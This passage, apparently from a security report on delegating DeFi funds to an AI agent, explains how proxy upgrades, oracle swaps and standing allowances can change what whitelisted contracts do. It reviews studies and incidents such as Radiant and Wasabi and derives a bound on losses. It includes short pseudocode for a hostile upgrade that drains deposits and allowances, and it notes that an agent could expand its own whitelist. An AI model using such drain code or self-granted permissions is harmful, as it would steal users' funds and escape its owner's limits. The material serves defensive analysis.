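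The better procedure is to stop new deposits first and remove the target later. The editor can call `revokeFunction` for "deposit" and leave "redeem" in place until the position is empty. With a Merkle tree, the new version can omit the deposit entry and keep the redemption entry. The owner should also cancel the vault's token allowance.

In Morpho's emergency procedure, the Curator or a Sentinel first sets the caps to zero, and then the Allocator or a Sentinel withdraws the money. The Curator proposes removing the adapter only when it is empty, so the seven-day minimum for removal does not slow down an emergency exit. The vault calculates its total assets from the amounts its adapters report, so removing an adapter early could leave the money in it out of the vault's accounts.

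Even withdrawing money can harm depositors if it happens too soon. If a borrower will never repay but the loan keeps earning interest on paper, the vault's share price becomes too high. If the Allocator then brings cash into the vault, the first depositors to leave redeem at the inflated price and the rest bear a larger loss. Morpho's instructions for this case are to cut the caps, stop the share price from rising, and only then withdraw.

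### Whether a list can open up in ways nobody intended

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models how permissions change. Its model uses a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that thing. Commands change the table if certain rights are already in it. For example, Alice may give Bob the right to read a file if she owns it. Commands can also create new rows and columns. The paper's safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right into a cell that did not have it.

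They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system of this kind. Their proof uses the table to simulate a computer, with the rights in the cells as its memory and the commands as its steps. The right in question appears only if the program eventually stops. An algorithm that solved the safety question could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

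The result applies to the general question. Harrison and colleagues also found restricted cases that an algorithm can decide. *Foundational Results*, Matt Bishop's chapter in the textbook *Computer Security*, describes a specific system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also from 1976, for which an algorithm can decide the question in time proportional to the system's size.

A particular whitelist can therefore be easy to analyse. The editor of a dynamic whitelist can always add an entry, so the literal answer to the safety question is yes. It is more useful to ask whether anyone other than the editor can change the list. With the Roles Modifier, an owner can work this out by tracing who controls the editor's address, who can replace those people, and so on. This is quick if the address is a multisig with three key holders.

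An agent can expand its own whitelist if the owner's account is the list editor and the agent's list includes the Roles Modifier with all functions allowed. The agent can then have the account call `allowTarget` to add any contract. As with MetaMask's delegation manager, the remedy is to keep the Roles Modifier off the agent's list.

The impossibility result matters more when the editor is a complicated contract, such as a voting system that can create new roles and change its own rules. No tool can give the right answer for every such contract. A tool can still report a possible leak whenever it cannot rule one out, much as Miller's TA assumes the worst about every program. Owners can make the analysis easier by choosing an editor with few powers and fixed rules.

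### How the ENS DAO reviews its manager's permissions

A DAO governs the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names. The DAO hired the asset manager karpatkey (now kpk) to invest its endowment through the Zodiac Roles Modifier. In *Approve further actions and strategies for the Endowment*, karpatkey wrote that its permissions were "not static" and that the DAO had to execute any change to them. The endowment held about $30.1 million at the time.

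These changes can be large. *Self Audit*, a review of the third update, lists 92 transactions. Of these, 28 give contracts unlimited token allowances, 18 open targets to selected functions and only four revoke a target. The rest mostly set limits on functions and their arguments. A single wrong address among the 28 allowances could put an entire token balance at risk.

Few voters will check 92 transactions by hand. *Auditing Steps*, a guide on the ENS forum, directs them to a comparison of the old and proposed permissions, with additions in green and removals in red. They are supposed to verify first that the "old" version matches the permissions in force. Otherwise the comparison could hide a new permission by showing it as already granted.

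The DAO's voters also asked for independent reviews. According to ENS DAO, karpatkey responded by hiring ThirdGuard, a company that monitors blockchain risks, and paid for the reviews. The reviewer's fee therefore came from the manager whose powers it was checking. The seventh update was to wait for a review by another firm, Blockful, and ENS DAO's *Endowment permissions to karpatkey* shows that the update was revised to remove EURC, a euro token.

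The eighth update came to a vote in March 2026. It disabled an old version of the Roles Modifier and revoked permissions that the manager no longer needed. coltron.eth, who submitted it, also listed new permissions to trade two tokens. *Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, a thread on the ENS forum, contains a security review with tests that anyone can rerun. The reviewer found that the transactions did what the proposal described, but this doesn't establish whether the new permissions were a good idea.

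Tally's *Endowment permissions to karpatkey* (2026) records about 1.22 million votes in favour and 0.09 against, with 1 million needed for a quorum. The near-unanimous result gives little sign of how many voters examined the details, so much of the protection probably comes from the few people who ran the tests. These reviews also begin only when someone proposes a change to the permissions, so voters have no proposal to review when a contract already on the list gets new code at the same address.

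## How a contract's behaviour changes while its address stays the same

Nobody can edit a contract's code after it is deployed on Ethereum. To fix bugs and add features without asking every user to move to a new address, developers build contracts that take part of their behaviour from a source they can change. The most common type is the proxy, which runs the code of a separate implementation contract.

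### A call to a proxy

Suppose the lending pool in the invented example is a proxy, and the agent supplies 2,000 USDC. The call then goes through these steps:

1. The owner's account calls the pool's address with the function "supply" and the amount.
2. The proxy's own code has no "supply" function, so its fallback function runs. This function handles every call that matches nothing else.
3. The fallback function reads the implementation's address from the proxy's storage.
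4. It runs the implementation's code with an instruction called DELEGATECALL, passing on the call's data unchanged.
5. That code collects the USDC and records the deposit in the proxy's storage.
6. The proxy returns the result to the account, or reverts if the code failed.

Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, explain how DELEGATECALL differs from an ordinary CALL. CALL runs the called contract's code on that contract's own data, while DELEGATECALL runs the code on the data of the contract that borrowed it, and the sender is still whoever called the borrowing contract. The implementation in the example therefore holds no deposits. When the proxy runs the implementation's code and that code calls the USDC contract to move tokens, the call comes from the proxy, so the code can use any token allowance the proxy has.

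A contract's storage is a row of numbered slots, each 32 bytes long. Compilers usually give a contract's variables the first slots, starting from 0. If the proxy kept the implementation's address in slot 0, the implementation's first variable could overwrite it, because both use the same storage. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-1967*, a standard that many developers call EIP-1967, avoids this with a slot far from the ones compilers use:

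```
slot = keccak256("eip1967.proxy.implementation") - 1
     = 0x360894a13ba1a3210667c828492db98dca3e2076cc3735a920a3ca505d382bbc
```

keccak256 is Ethereum's usual hash function. Subtracting 1 from the hash gives a slot number with no known matching input, so an attacker cannot craft an entry in another table that occupies the same slot. Every proxy that follows the standard uses this slot, so anyone can read it to find out which code a call will run.

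Not every proxy follows this standard. USDC is itself a proxy, and Etherscan lists it under an older pattern, which uses a different slot.

### An upgrade overwrites the stored address

To upgrade the pool, its developers deploy the new code as a separate contract with its own address. The upgrade admin then calls a function that works roughly like this:

```
upgradeTo(newImplementation):
    require caller == upgrade admin
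    require newImplementation contains code
    storage[slot] = newImplementation
    emit Upgraded(newImplementation)
```

From the next call on, the third step above reads the new address and the fourth runs the new code. The pool keeps its address, its USDC and its record of deposits. The change can be made in one transaction, which depositors don't have to sign. That transaction can also run a setup function in the new code, for example to set a new variable's starting value.

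The sample code in ERC-1967 leaves developers to add the check on the caller, and some forget it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications*, searched about 60 million Ethereum contracts and found 15 whose upgrade functions lacked a proper check, which could let anyone install new code. The last line of the sample function records the change in the blockchain's log, a step the standard recommends but does not require.

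Ebrahimi and colleagues found that about two thirds of the proxies on Ethereum have no upgrade function and only forward calls to a fixed implementation. Developers use these because a small forwarding contract is much cheaper to deploy than another full copy of the implementation. An owner who finds a DELEGATECALL in a pool's code therefore has to check whether anyone can change the address it calls.

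### Where the power to upgrade sits

Upgradeable proxies come in four main types. They differ in where the upgrade function sits and in how much one change affects.

| Type | Location of the implementation's address | Location of the upgrade function | Reach of one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | the proxy's storage | the proxy's side | that proxy |
| UUPS | the proxy's storage | the implementation | that proxy |
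| Beacon | a separate contract, the beacon | the beacon | every proxy that uses the beacon |
| Diamond | a table in the proxy's storage, with an entry for each function | usually one of the listed contracts | one or more functions of that proxy |

A transparent proxy handles upgrades itself and checks the caller's address to decide where each call goes. Only the admin can reach the proxy's administrative functions, and ordinary users' calls are forwarded to the implementation. This separation matters because two functions with different names can have the same four-byte selector. Without it, a user who meant to call the implementation could trigger an administrative function in the proxy instead.

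*ERC-1822* (Barros and Gallagher, 2019) proposed the Universal Upgradeable Proxy Standard (UUPS). In this design, the proxy is very simple and the implementation contains the upgrade function. The implementation also contains the rule on who may upgrade, so an upgrade can change that rule. A pool that needed five signatures for its last upgrade might need only one for the next. If the new code has no working upgrade function, nobody can upgrade the pool again.

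The sample code in ERC-1967 includes a test to prevent this. It switches to the new implementation, uses the new code's own upgrade function to switch back to the old one, and checks that this worked before making the change final.

A beacon proxy stores the address of a beacon contract and reads the current implementation address from it on each call. According to Etherscan, developers commonly use beacons for many similar contracts that have to run the same version. If the vault in the invented example is one of 200 vaults on the same beacon, one transaction changes the code that all 200 run. The new address is stored in the beacon and the vault's own storage does not change, so anyone checking what code the vault runs has to check the beacon as well.

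A diamond splits its functions among several contracts, called facets, and looks up the right facet for each call. Etherscan's example is the LiFiDiamond contract of LI.FI, a service that routes swaps across markets and blockchains. If the router in the example were a diamond, its admin could replace the code behind "swap" without changing the other functions. The admin could also add functions that did not exist when the owner reviewed the contract.

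The last column of the table describes the contracts, not who controls them. One key can be the upgrade admin of many transparent proxies, and anyone who steals it can upgrade them all.

### Changes without a proxy

A contract can also change its behaviour while its own code stays the same. In what Li and colleagues call the strategy pattern, a main contract keeps the data and uses an ordinary CALL to have other contracts do part of the work. It stores their addresses, which an administrator can replace. For example, a router might use a separate module to find the market with the best price. A new module can't rewrite the router's data directly, since CALL gives the module access only to its own data. But if the router relies on the module's result, a malicious module can send every trade to a market that the module's author controls.

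A lending pool's behaviour can also change when its administrator switches its oracle, the contract that supplies the prices the pool uses to decide how much someone may borrow. Suppose the pool lends up to 80% of the value of the collateral and accepts a token that trades at one cent. If the new oracle gives the token's price as $100, a borrower can post 1,000 tokens, worth $10 in total, and borrow 80,000 USDC, which could include money the agent supplied. Comparing the pool's code before and after the switch would show no difference, because only a stored address has changed.

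An administrator can also change a contract's behaviour by changing its limits or fees. Raising the share of collateral that people can borrow against makes bad loans more likely, and raising a withdrawal fee takes more from each depositor who withdraws. Adding an adapter to a Morpho vault also changes the vault's behaviour while its address stays the same.

Tokens can have such switches too. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) describes one in the contract for USDT, a dollar token issued by Tether. The owner can declare the contract deprecated, after which it redirects users' calls to a new contract the owner chooses. This gives the owner much the same power as an upgrade admin, although the contract is not a standard proxy.

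Ethereum once let deployers replace the code at an address outright. Its CREATE2 instruction calculates a new contract's address from the deployer's address, a number the deployer chooses and the setup code. The setup code can copy the contract's final code from elsewhere, so the same setup code can produce different contracts. A deployer could erase a contract with the SELFDESTRUCT instruction, then use CREATE2 to put different code at the same address. Erasing the contract also erased its stored data, which made this method a poor choice for a pool that records deposits.

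The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-6780* mostly closed this route when Ethereum adopted it in 2024. SELFDESTRUCT still sends the contract's native currency elsewhere, but it now deletes the code only if it is called in the same transaction that created the contract. The security company Dedaub (2023) had studied past transactions and concluded that the change would affect few projects.

An address with no code can still receive some later, so a whitelist should not include contracts before their deployment. Other blockchains have to adopt the change separately, so an owner whose account is on one of them needs to check that it has done so.

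### How often contracts are upgraded

In *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) searched past transactions on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain (BSC), a similar network, for upgrades. They began with contracts that had used DELEGATECALL to run code from at least two other contracts. They analysed the code of these contracts and kept those that read the other contract's address from their own storage, since an address written into the code cannot change. They then tracked the stored addresses over time and counted a contract as upgraded if its stored address had changed.

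One team found 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and BSC, of which 83,085 had been upgraded. Only 24,955 of the upgraded contracts, or 30.0%, followed ERC-1967 or ERC-1822. The team found stored addresses in 196 different locations, so a tool that reads only the standard slots misses many upgrades. The data end at block 18,000,000 on Ethereum and block 32,000,000 on BSC, both reached in the second half of 2023.

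Many contracts also change together. On Ethereum, 65,196 upgraded contracts shared 7,123 sequences of implementations, an average of about nine contracts per sequence. Wang and colleagues give wallets as a typical case of this sharing. One flaw in shared code can affect thousands of contracts.

The share of upgradeable contracts that people have upgraded is probably lower than the roughly one in ten suggested by the two totals. The first step of the search removed every contract that had only ever run code from one other contract, which excluded most proxies that have never changed. The method also misses changes made without DELEGATECALL, and some diamonds, because their tables of addresses are hard to read from outside.

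Other studies give much lower rates. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that 583 of 32,186 Ethereum proxies with public source code, or 1.8%, had changed implementation by March 2024. Its search compares a proxy's implementation at two dates and checks the time between them only if the two differ, so it can miss a proxy that switched to new code and back again. Wang and colleagues found 1,867 upgrades that returned to an earlier implementation address.

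Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024), in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, classed 3% of 44 million Ethereum contracts as upgradeable and found upgrades in 0.34% of those. They relied on optional log entries that contracts emit during an upgrade. They also report that about 90% of contracts had only one recorded transaction, usually the one that created them.

These averages are a poor guide to the contracts on a DeFi whitelist, because they include so many unused contracts. An owner is more likely to list a large pool whose developers are still working on it. *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (Jin, Liu and Monperrus, 2025) looks at use instead, with data up to the end of 2024, and reports that the three contracts that others depend on most can all be altered. A typical transaction with a contract in 2024 involved four different contracts, so the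 code behind a single call can change in several places. DELEGATECALL made up 14.42% of all calls between contracts that year, although this includes calls through proxies that nobody can upgrade.

*USCSA* (2025), a newer and much smaller study, measures vulnerabilities instead of upgrade rates. Its automated tool reported 4,872 possible vulnerabilities in 3,546 upgradeable contracts. The researchers checked a sample of 500 contracts by hand and estimated the tool's precision at about 92%.

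### Failed and malicious upgrades

Wang and colleagues also collected 37 upgrade-related security incidents from four public databases. The incidents run up to October 2024 and involve more blockchains than the contract count covers.

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty initialisation | 4 | Ronin Bridge, about $12 million, August 2024 |
| Collision between old and new code, or between a proxy and its implementation | 7 | EFVault, about $5.1 million, February 2023 |
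| Flawed business logic | 12 | XBridge, about $1.8 million, April 2024 |
| Malicious code | 14 | Meerkat Finance, about $32 million, March 2021 |

Initialisation means giving a contract its first settings, such as who owns it. At Ronin Bridge, an upgrade added a variable that a security check depended on, but nobody set it, so it stayed at zero and attackers could get past the check. The costliest of the 37 incidents was also an initialisation failure. The developers of Parity, a wallet, had not initialised a contract whose code was shared by many users' wallets. In November 2017, someone made themselves the contract's owner and destroyed it with SELFDESTRUCT, which permanently locked up about $155 million. EIP-6780 would now prevent the destruction but not the takeover.

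A storage collision happens when new code uses a storage slot for something different from what the old code kept there. EFVault had stored its maximum deposit, a very large number, in one slot. The second version read that slot, which still held the old number, as a multiplier for valuing assets, so the vault calculated profits that were far too high and paid them out. Each version could have passed a review on its own, because the fault came from running the new code on the old data.

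An upgrade can also break other contracts by removing a function they need. This happened in May 2023 at Aave, a large lending protocol, when an upgrade on the Polygon network froze about $110 million for a week. Such changes are common. Liu and colleagues found 4,334 changes across 276 proxies that could break existing calls, and traced 584 failed uses on Ethereum to them.

The business-logic errors range from a single wrong character to flaws that build up over several upgrades. In SafeMoon's code, a misplaced exclamation mark reversed the check on who could create new tokens, so everyone except the people with permission could create them. XBridge's flaw came from two upgrades, one that let a token's registered owner withdraw tokens without having deposited any and another that let attackers register themselves as the owner.

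Even an urgent fix can introduce a new vulnerability. Liu and colleagues describe the case of Pike Finance, which lost about $300,000 to a logic bug on 26 April 2024. Its team upgraded the contract to repair the bug, but the new version included extra code whose variables moved the existing ones to different storage slots. The contract could no longer read the record that it had been initialised. Another attacker used this to take over as administrator, upgraded the contract to a malicious version and stole $1.6 million.

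Attacks using malicious code were the largest group. Most of these attackers had stolen private keys, including those behind the largest theft, about $58 million from Radiant. Others got malicious code into Atlantis Loans and Curio through votes, or used Perpy Finance's upgrade function, which was open to anyone. Wang and colleagues classify Meerkat Finance as a "rug pull", a theft by the people running the project. At Wilder World, one compromised governance contract was enough to upgrade eight others.

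The malicious code was usually short. It typically checked that the caller or recipient was the attacker, then transferred everything it could reach. Some attackers replaced the whole contract, which users soon notice because its normal functions stop working. Others kept the old code and added one function, so deposits and withdrawals carried on as before. The code at Atlantis Loans also took tokens directly from users who had given the contract an allowance.

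The other 23 incidents came mainly from mistakes, though Wang and colleagues suspect that a few were intentional. In one of these, an upgrade at Ankr removed the limit on who could create tokens just before someone exploited the change. An owner therefore has to consider whether an upgrade admin is careful as well as honest.

Two of the study's figures may overstate the problem. Its total of more than $400 million in losses appears to include Aave's $110 million, which depositors could access again after a week. Of the 31,407 security issues it reports in the wider set of contracts, 19,619 are proxies whose standard slot for an admin's address was never filled. ERC-1967 makes that slot optional, and a UUPS proxy can keep its upgrade rules in the implementation, so an empty slot is often harmless.

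### OWASP's new category

*Proxy & Upgradeability Vulnerabilities* (2026) ranks tenth in the Smart Contract Top 10 for 2026 from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security flaws. It covers upgrade functions that anyone can call, initialisation that an attacker can run or repeat, and storage collisions. It also covers control of the upgrade admin's role, which overlaps with the list's top category, access control. OWASP recommends giving that role to a robust governance process or an account with several signers, and announcing upgrades early enough for others to review them.

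News of the category often cites a figure of $905 million. According to Zealynx, a smart contract auditing company, this is roughly the total lost in all 122 incidents from 2025 in the data behind the whole list, not the cost of failed upgrades alone. About $223 million of the losses that year came from an arithmetic error, unrelated to upgrades, at the trading protocol Cetus. The examples under the new category are far smaller: $1.55 million at Kinto and more than $10 million across a campaign against proxies that their developers had not yet initialised.

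The $905 million counts only losses from contracts themselves, so it also leaves out some losses in which borrowed code played a part, such as the roughly $1.5 billion that thieves took from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The thieves had tampered with the website Bybit's signers used, so the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer from a smart account but was a DELEGATECALL to the thieves' code. That code ran on the account's own storage, so it could give the thieves control of the account without changing its address.

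## What an upgrade does to a permission already granted

When a permitted contract gets new code, the owner's delegation and its checks stay the same, but a permitted call can have a completely different result. The new code may also be able to take the owner's money without any call from the agent.

### Authority when the code can change

Let R(d, k) be the set of everything that can happen to the owner's funds through the permitted calls of a delegation d while the listed contracts run code k. It includes later effects, such as what the pool does with a deposit. When the owner reviews the contracts before signing, they examine R(d, k₀), where k₀ is the code at each address on that day. In the invented example, this set includes a borrower failing to repay the pool but, if the pool's code is sound, not the pool sending the owner's deposit to a stranger.

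If someone can replace the code, the owner has to consider every version that could run:

Authority(d) = ⋃ R(d, k), for all k in K

K is the set of all versions the upgrade admins could install, and the union ⋃ includes an outcome if any of those versions allows it. If nobody can change the contracts, K contains only k₀ and the owner's review covers everything. If an admin can install any code, the union includes the loss of everything the contract's address can reach. An admin can also upgrade more than once, so k really stands for a sequence of versions.

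By this definition, an upgrade on day 20 does not increase the delegation's authority. The admin could have installed the same code on day 1, so the outcome was already possible when the owner signed.

In Miller's terms, the owner put the pool on the list on the basis of BA, which accounts for the known behaviour of the pool's code. Replaceable code has no known behaviour, so the owner is left with TA, which covers the worst case. The owner can narrow it again only by trusting the upgrade admin to behave well and protect its keys. That trust may be reasonable, since most admins never install hostile code, but reading the pool's code provides no evidence for it.

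An upgrade can give the pool arbitrary new code, but that code cannot forge the owner's signature or rewrite the delegation. It also cannot move USDC that the owner has neither deposited nor allowed the pool to collect, because the USDC contract would reject the transfer.

### Deposits, allowances and future calls

Suppose a thief steals the upgrade admin's key and installs this code in the lending pool:

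```
withdraw(token, amount, recipient):
    token.transfer(attacker, token.balanceOf(this))

sweep(user):
    amount = min(USDC.allowance(user, this), USDC.balanceOf(user))
    USDC.transferFrom(user, attacker, amount)

supply(token, amount):
    token.transferFrom(caller, attacker, amount)
```

The "withdraw" function used to pay depositors and now sends the pool's entire balance of a token to the attacker. The "sweep" function is new and takes tokens from the accounts of users who have given the pool an allowance. The "supply" function still collects a deposit but passes it to the attacker. The owner's money is therefore exposed in three ways:

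| What the new code can take | Do the delegation's checks run? | What the owner can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Funds already deposited | No | Withdraw them before the theft |
| Tokens in the account, up to the standing allowance | No | Cancel the allowance |
| Tokens the agent sends in future calls | Yes | Disable the delegation |

The delegation manager checks only calls that the agent makes through it. The attacker can call "withdraw" or "sweep" directly from their own address, without involving the manager or the owner's account. For "sweep", the USDC contract checks that the pool has an allowance and moves the money. Neither the daily cap of 5,000 USDC nor the 30-day expiry affects this transfer.

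An owner who disables the delegation after an upgrade and then waits for news can still lose both the deposit and the rest of the account.

### Which limits still work

In the agent's own calls, a condition keeps its value if the information it uses comes from somewhere the upgrade admin doesn't control.

| Condition | Where the information comes from | After a hostile upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | the blockchain's clock | still stops the agent's calls |
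| Cap on the measured fall in the USDC balance | the USDC contract | still limits each call |
| Cap on the "amount" argument | the call's data | the pool can collect more than this if its allowance permits |
| Function name | the call's data | no longer determines what the code does |
| Fixed recipient | the call's data | the new code can ignore it |
| Minimum number of vault shares received | the vault | the new code can report any number |

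The two kinds of cap give different results when the pool has a large allowance. Suppose the agent calls "supply" with an amount of 10 USDC, and the pool's new code collects 40,000. An enforcer that reads the amount from the call records 10 USDC and lets the call through. An enforcer that compares the account's USDC balance before and after the call detects the 40,000 drop and reverts the transaction. The attacker can still take the 40,000 by calling "sweep", so the measured cap gives full protection only if the pool has no standing allowance.

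The restrictions on the function name and arguments were the owner's most precise controls, but they also depend most on the contract's code. AllowedMethods compares only the four-byte function selector, which is the same for the old and new "withdraw" functions. The condition that requires the owner's address at byte 68 of the calldata still passes, even though the new code never uses that argument.

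Figures from the target contract are just as unreliable. An owner might require that a deposit of 5,000 USDC increase the account's vault shares by at least 4,900. This protects against a bad exchange rate if the vault's code works as intended. After an upgrade, the vault could keep the USDC and issue 4,900 worthless shares, or report 4,900 shares without creating any. It is more useful to require that a withdrawal increase the account's USDC balance by the requested amount, because the USDC contract supplies that figure. If the vault pays nothing, the call reverts and the agent can clearly tell that something is wrong, although the deposit may already be gone.

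### A bound on the loss

The most that an owner can lose through one hostile contract is

L = D + min(A, B) + min(B − min(A, B), c × n)

D is the amount already deposited in the contract, and B is the idle balance, the USDC still in the owner's account. A is the contract's standing allowance. The delegation lets the agent send at most c a day, and n is the number of daily windows in which it can send before the owner revokes the delegation.

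The attacker can take all of D and, through the allowance, the smaller of A and B. That leaves B − min(A, B) in the account, from which the agent may keep depositing up to c a day.

Suppose the agent in the invented example has supplied 5,000 USDC to the pool on each of the first twelve days. The pool then holds 60,000 USDC from the account, which has 40,000 left. A thief upgrades the pool that night, and two more daily windows pass before the owner disables the delegation.

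| Standing allowance | Deposits lost | Lost through the allowance | Lost through the agent's calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 60,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 75,000 |
| None | 60,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 70,000 |

Removing the unlimited allowance saves 30,000 USDC. Revoking the delegation a day sooner saves 5,000 USDC if there is no standing allowance. It saves nothing if the allowance is unlimited, because the attacker has already emptied the account.

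The difference is larger early on. After the first day's deposit, the pool has 5,000 USDC and the account has 95,000. With an unlimited allowance, the owner could still lose all 100,000, so depositing gradually gives no protection from the pool. Without an unlimited allowance, the most the owner could lose is 5,000 + 10,000, or 15,000.

An account with no standing allowance can still make deposits. In a single transaction, it can approve exactly the deposit amount, call "supply", and reset any unused allowance to zero. The permission for this must fix the pool as the spender and count the approved amount towards the daily cap. The extra calls cost some gas each time.

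None of this reduces D, which grows every day that the agent deposits. To limit D, the owner needs to cap the total held in each contract. If the agent could keep at most 20,000 USDC in the pool and the pool had no standing allowance, the loss through the pool would be at most 20,000 USDC. The enforcer should calculate the position from the USDC sent and returned, since the pool's own figure could be false.

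The agent can get more windows than the owner expects. If the cap resets at midnight and the upgrade happens at 23:50, an owner who revokes the delegation twenty minutes later has still given the agent two windows, in which it could have sent 10,000 USDC.

The bound covers one contract and one token, and it treats B as fixed. If the same key can upgrade both the pool and the vault, the owner has to add up the deposits in both contracts and do the same for the allowances. If the agent redeems vault shares while the pool still has an unlimited allowance, the attacker can take the returned USDC too. Each other token for which the pool has an allowance needs its own calculation.

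The formula treats the whole deposit as lost, even though a pool lends out much of its money and the attacker may be unable to collect it all at once. It also assumes that each future deposit comes with its own allowance. If future deposits instead rely on a standing allowance that the attacker has already used up, they fail and the loss is smaller. Attackers usually try to take the maximum, as the incidents collected by Wang and colleagues show.

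Finally, the formula holds only if the USDC contract, the owner's account and the enforcers keep working as before, the cap measures the actual outflow, and the account uses ordinary calls. If the agent could make the account run the pool's code through DELEGATECALL, which the thieves used on Bybit's account, new code in the pool could take everything the account owns.

### Radiant Capital, October 2024

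Radiant Capital ran lending pools on Arbitrum, BNB Chain, Ethereum and Base, with code adapted from Aave's. It controlled them through multisig accounts with eleven signers, any three of whom could approve a transaction. The attack began in September 2024, according to SecurityWeek, when a developer received a Telegram message from someone posing as a trusted former contractor. The attackers then infected the devices of at least three developers with malware. Radiant and the security firm Mandiant later linked them to North Korea.

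The developers kept their private keys on hardware wallets, separate devices that sign transactions. The malware made the Safe website display a legitimate transaction while it sent a malicious one to the hardware wallet. Halborn, a security company, explains that the team had simulated and reviewed its transactions but was "blind signing", or approving data the device does not show in readable form. Transactions sometimes failed in normal use, so requests to sign again did not look suspicious, and the attackers collected the signatures over several attempts. Rekt's *Radiant Capital* (2024) reports that the attackers had deployed their malicious contract two weeks before the theft, and that an attempt on Arbitrum failed six days before it.

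On 16 October at 17:09:18 UTC, the attackers emptied the Arbitrum pools in a single transaction. Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack*, an analysis by another security company, gives the steps:

1. The attackers transferred ownership of the contract that controls the lending pool's implementation to a contract of their own.
2. They used this ownership to replace the lending pool's code.
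3. The new code went through Radiant's markets, which hold the tokens, and called a function in each that sends tokens to any given address.

The markets accept that last call only from the lending pool, which they identify by its address. The upgrade had not changed that address, so the markets released the money. Radiant's own contracts had the same weakness as a whitelist of addresses.

Hypernative, which monitored the contracts for Radiant, sent alerts about the ownership transfer, the upgrade and the removal of $32 million. All three happened in one transaction, so the alerts came too late for Arbitrum, but they gave warning for the other blockchains. Radiant's automatic response paused the pool on Ethereum 17 seconds after the attack and the one on BNB Chain 5 seconds later.

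The attackers still emptied the BNB Chain pools 80 seconds after the pause, taking about $18 million. A pause might have stopped someone exploiting a bug in the pool's code, but it did not stop the pool's owner from replacing that code. The pools on Ethereum and Base lost nothing. The attackers had deployed malicious contracts there too but never upgraded the pools, so the pause probably did little to protect them.

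Hacken argues that Radiant should have removed the compromised signers from its BNB Chain account as soon as the first attack happened. Radiant removed them 4 hours and 27 minutes after the attack on Arbitrum. Hacken sells a tool that automates such removals, and a team can act within seconds only if it has set up the approvals beforehand. Still, removing the signers would have addressed the actual problem, which was that the attackers could act as the pool's owner.

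According to Revoke.cash, a website for cancelling allowances, the attackers began using the allowances to take tokens from users' wallets three minutes after upgrading the pools. Withdrawing a deposit from Radiant did not cancel the allowance, so even former depositors could lose money.

Hacken puts these extra losses at $5 million to $6 million, while Revoke.cash puts them at about $10 million, on top of about $50 million from the pools. Coinlive cites a proposal to Radiant's DAO that gives $7.7 million for 2024 and another $1.2 million for the first quarter of 2025. The estimates probably differ partly because the sources stopped counting at different times. According to Revoke.cash, the malicious code is still installed on the Arbitrum and BNB Chain pools and still in use.

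Radiant set up a plan to repay lost deposits over time. *Feedback 104 (Survey): Remediation of Unlimited Allowance Exploit Losses*, a proposal to the DAO, would have compensated people who lost tokens through allowances, but only after depositors were fully repaid. The later vote on the question, *RFP-53*, failed. An owner with an unlimited allowance may therefore have a weaker claim to compensation than a depositor, even if the same upgrade caused both losses.

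Radiant afterwards introduced a 72-hour wait for changes to its contracts. Its business never recovered, and in June 2026 it announced it was winding down. The Defiant's *Radiant Capital Winds Down to a $2M Husk* (2026) puts its remaining deposits at $2.21 million, down from a peak of more than $300 million.

### Wasabi, April 2026

Wasabi is a leveraged trading platform where traders borrow to take larger positions. On 30 April 2026, a thief used a stolen key to drain its contracts on Ethereum, Base, Blast and Berachain. Wasabi put the losses at about $4.8 million of users' funds and $900,000 of its own, according to ChainCatcher's *Wasabi Protocol updates on the progress of security incident handling* (2026).

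The statement also explains how the thief got the key. A public server that Wasabi used for analysis had a diagnostic tool that could export the server's memory, and Wasabi had not properly password-protected it. The exported memory contained login details for another server, which eventually led the thief to the contracts' private keys.

A single wallet had administered Wasabi's contracts since their launch, so one key was enough. According to Hypernative's *When the Deployer Key Is the Only Admin* (2026), the wallet granted full admin rights to an address chosen by the attacker at 07:48 UTC. The rights took effect immediately, and the attacker emptied eight vaults on Ethereum at 07:49. Halborn notes that Wasabi's software supported timelocks, which could have delayed such grants, but the delay was set to zero.

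The two security companies disagree about how the attacker took the money. Halborn describes upgrades that put malicious code into several contracts without changing their addresses. According to Hypernative, the attacker upgraded only the trading pools, and drained the vaults through "strategyDeposit", a function already in the vaults' code. The function let an admin send a vault's assets to an investment strategy, but it accepted any address as the destination, so the attacker supplied a fake strategy.

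If Hypernative is right, much of the loss needed no upgrade. Its early estimates were about $2 million from the Ethereum vaults and $2.5 million from those on Base. The vaults' original code let an admin send their assets anywhere, so the theft was already in R(d, k₀), in the notation above. An owner who checked only whether someone could replace the code would have missed this function, which was just as dangerous.

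Hypernative also says that it flagged the attacker's contract at 07:46:23, about three minutes before the first theft, and that this left enough time to pause the vaults or withdraw. The company sells this kind of warning service, and Wasabi was not a customer. Its timeline also places the deployment of the flagged contract after the 07:48 grant, which is hard to reconcile with a 07:46 warning. Even if the warning came that early, a pause might not have stopped someone with full admin rights, as Radiant had found. Depositors with an automatic withdrawal rule might have got out in time.

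When Hypernative published its account, the upgraded pools on Ethereum and Base still contained the attacker's code.

### Upgrades that go wrong by mistake

Aave's older pool on Polygon froze in May 2023, with no theft involved, after Aave's governance voted to change the interest rates for four tokens (WETH, WBTC, USDT and WMATIC). The pool gets each token's rate from a separate contract, so the vote replaced those contracts and left the pool's own code unchanged.

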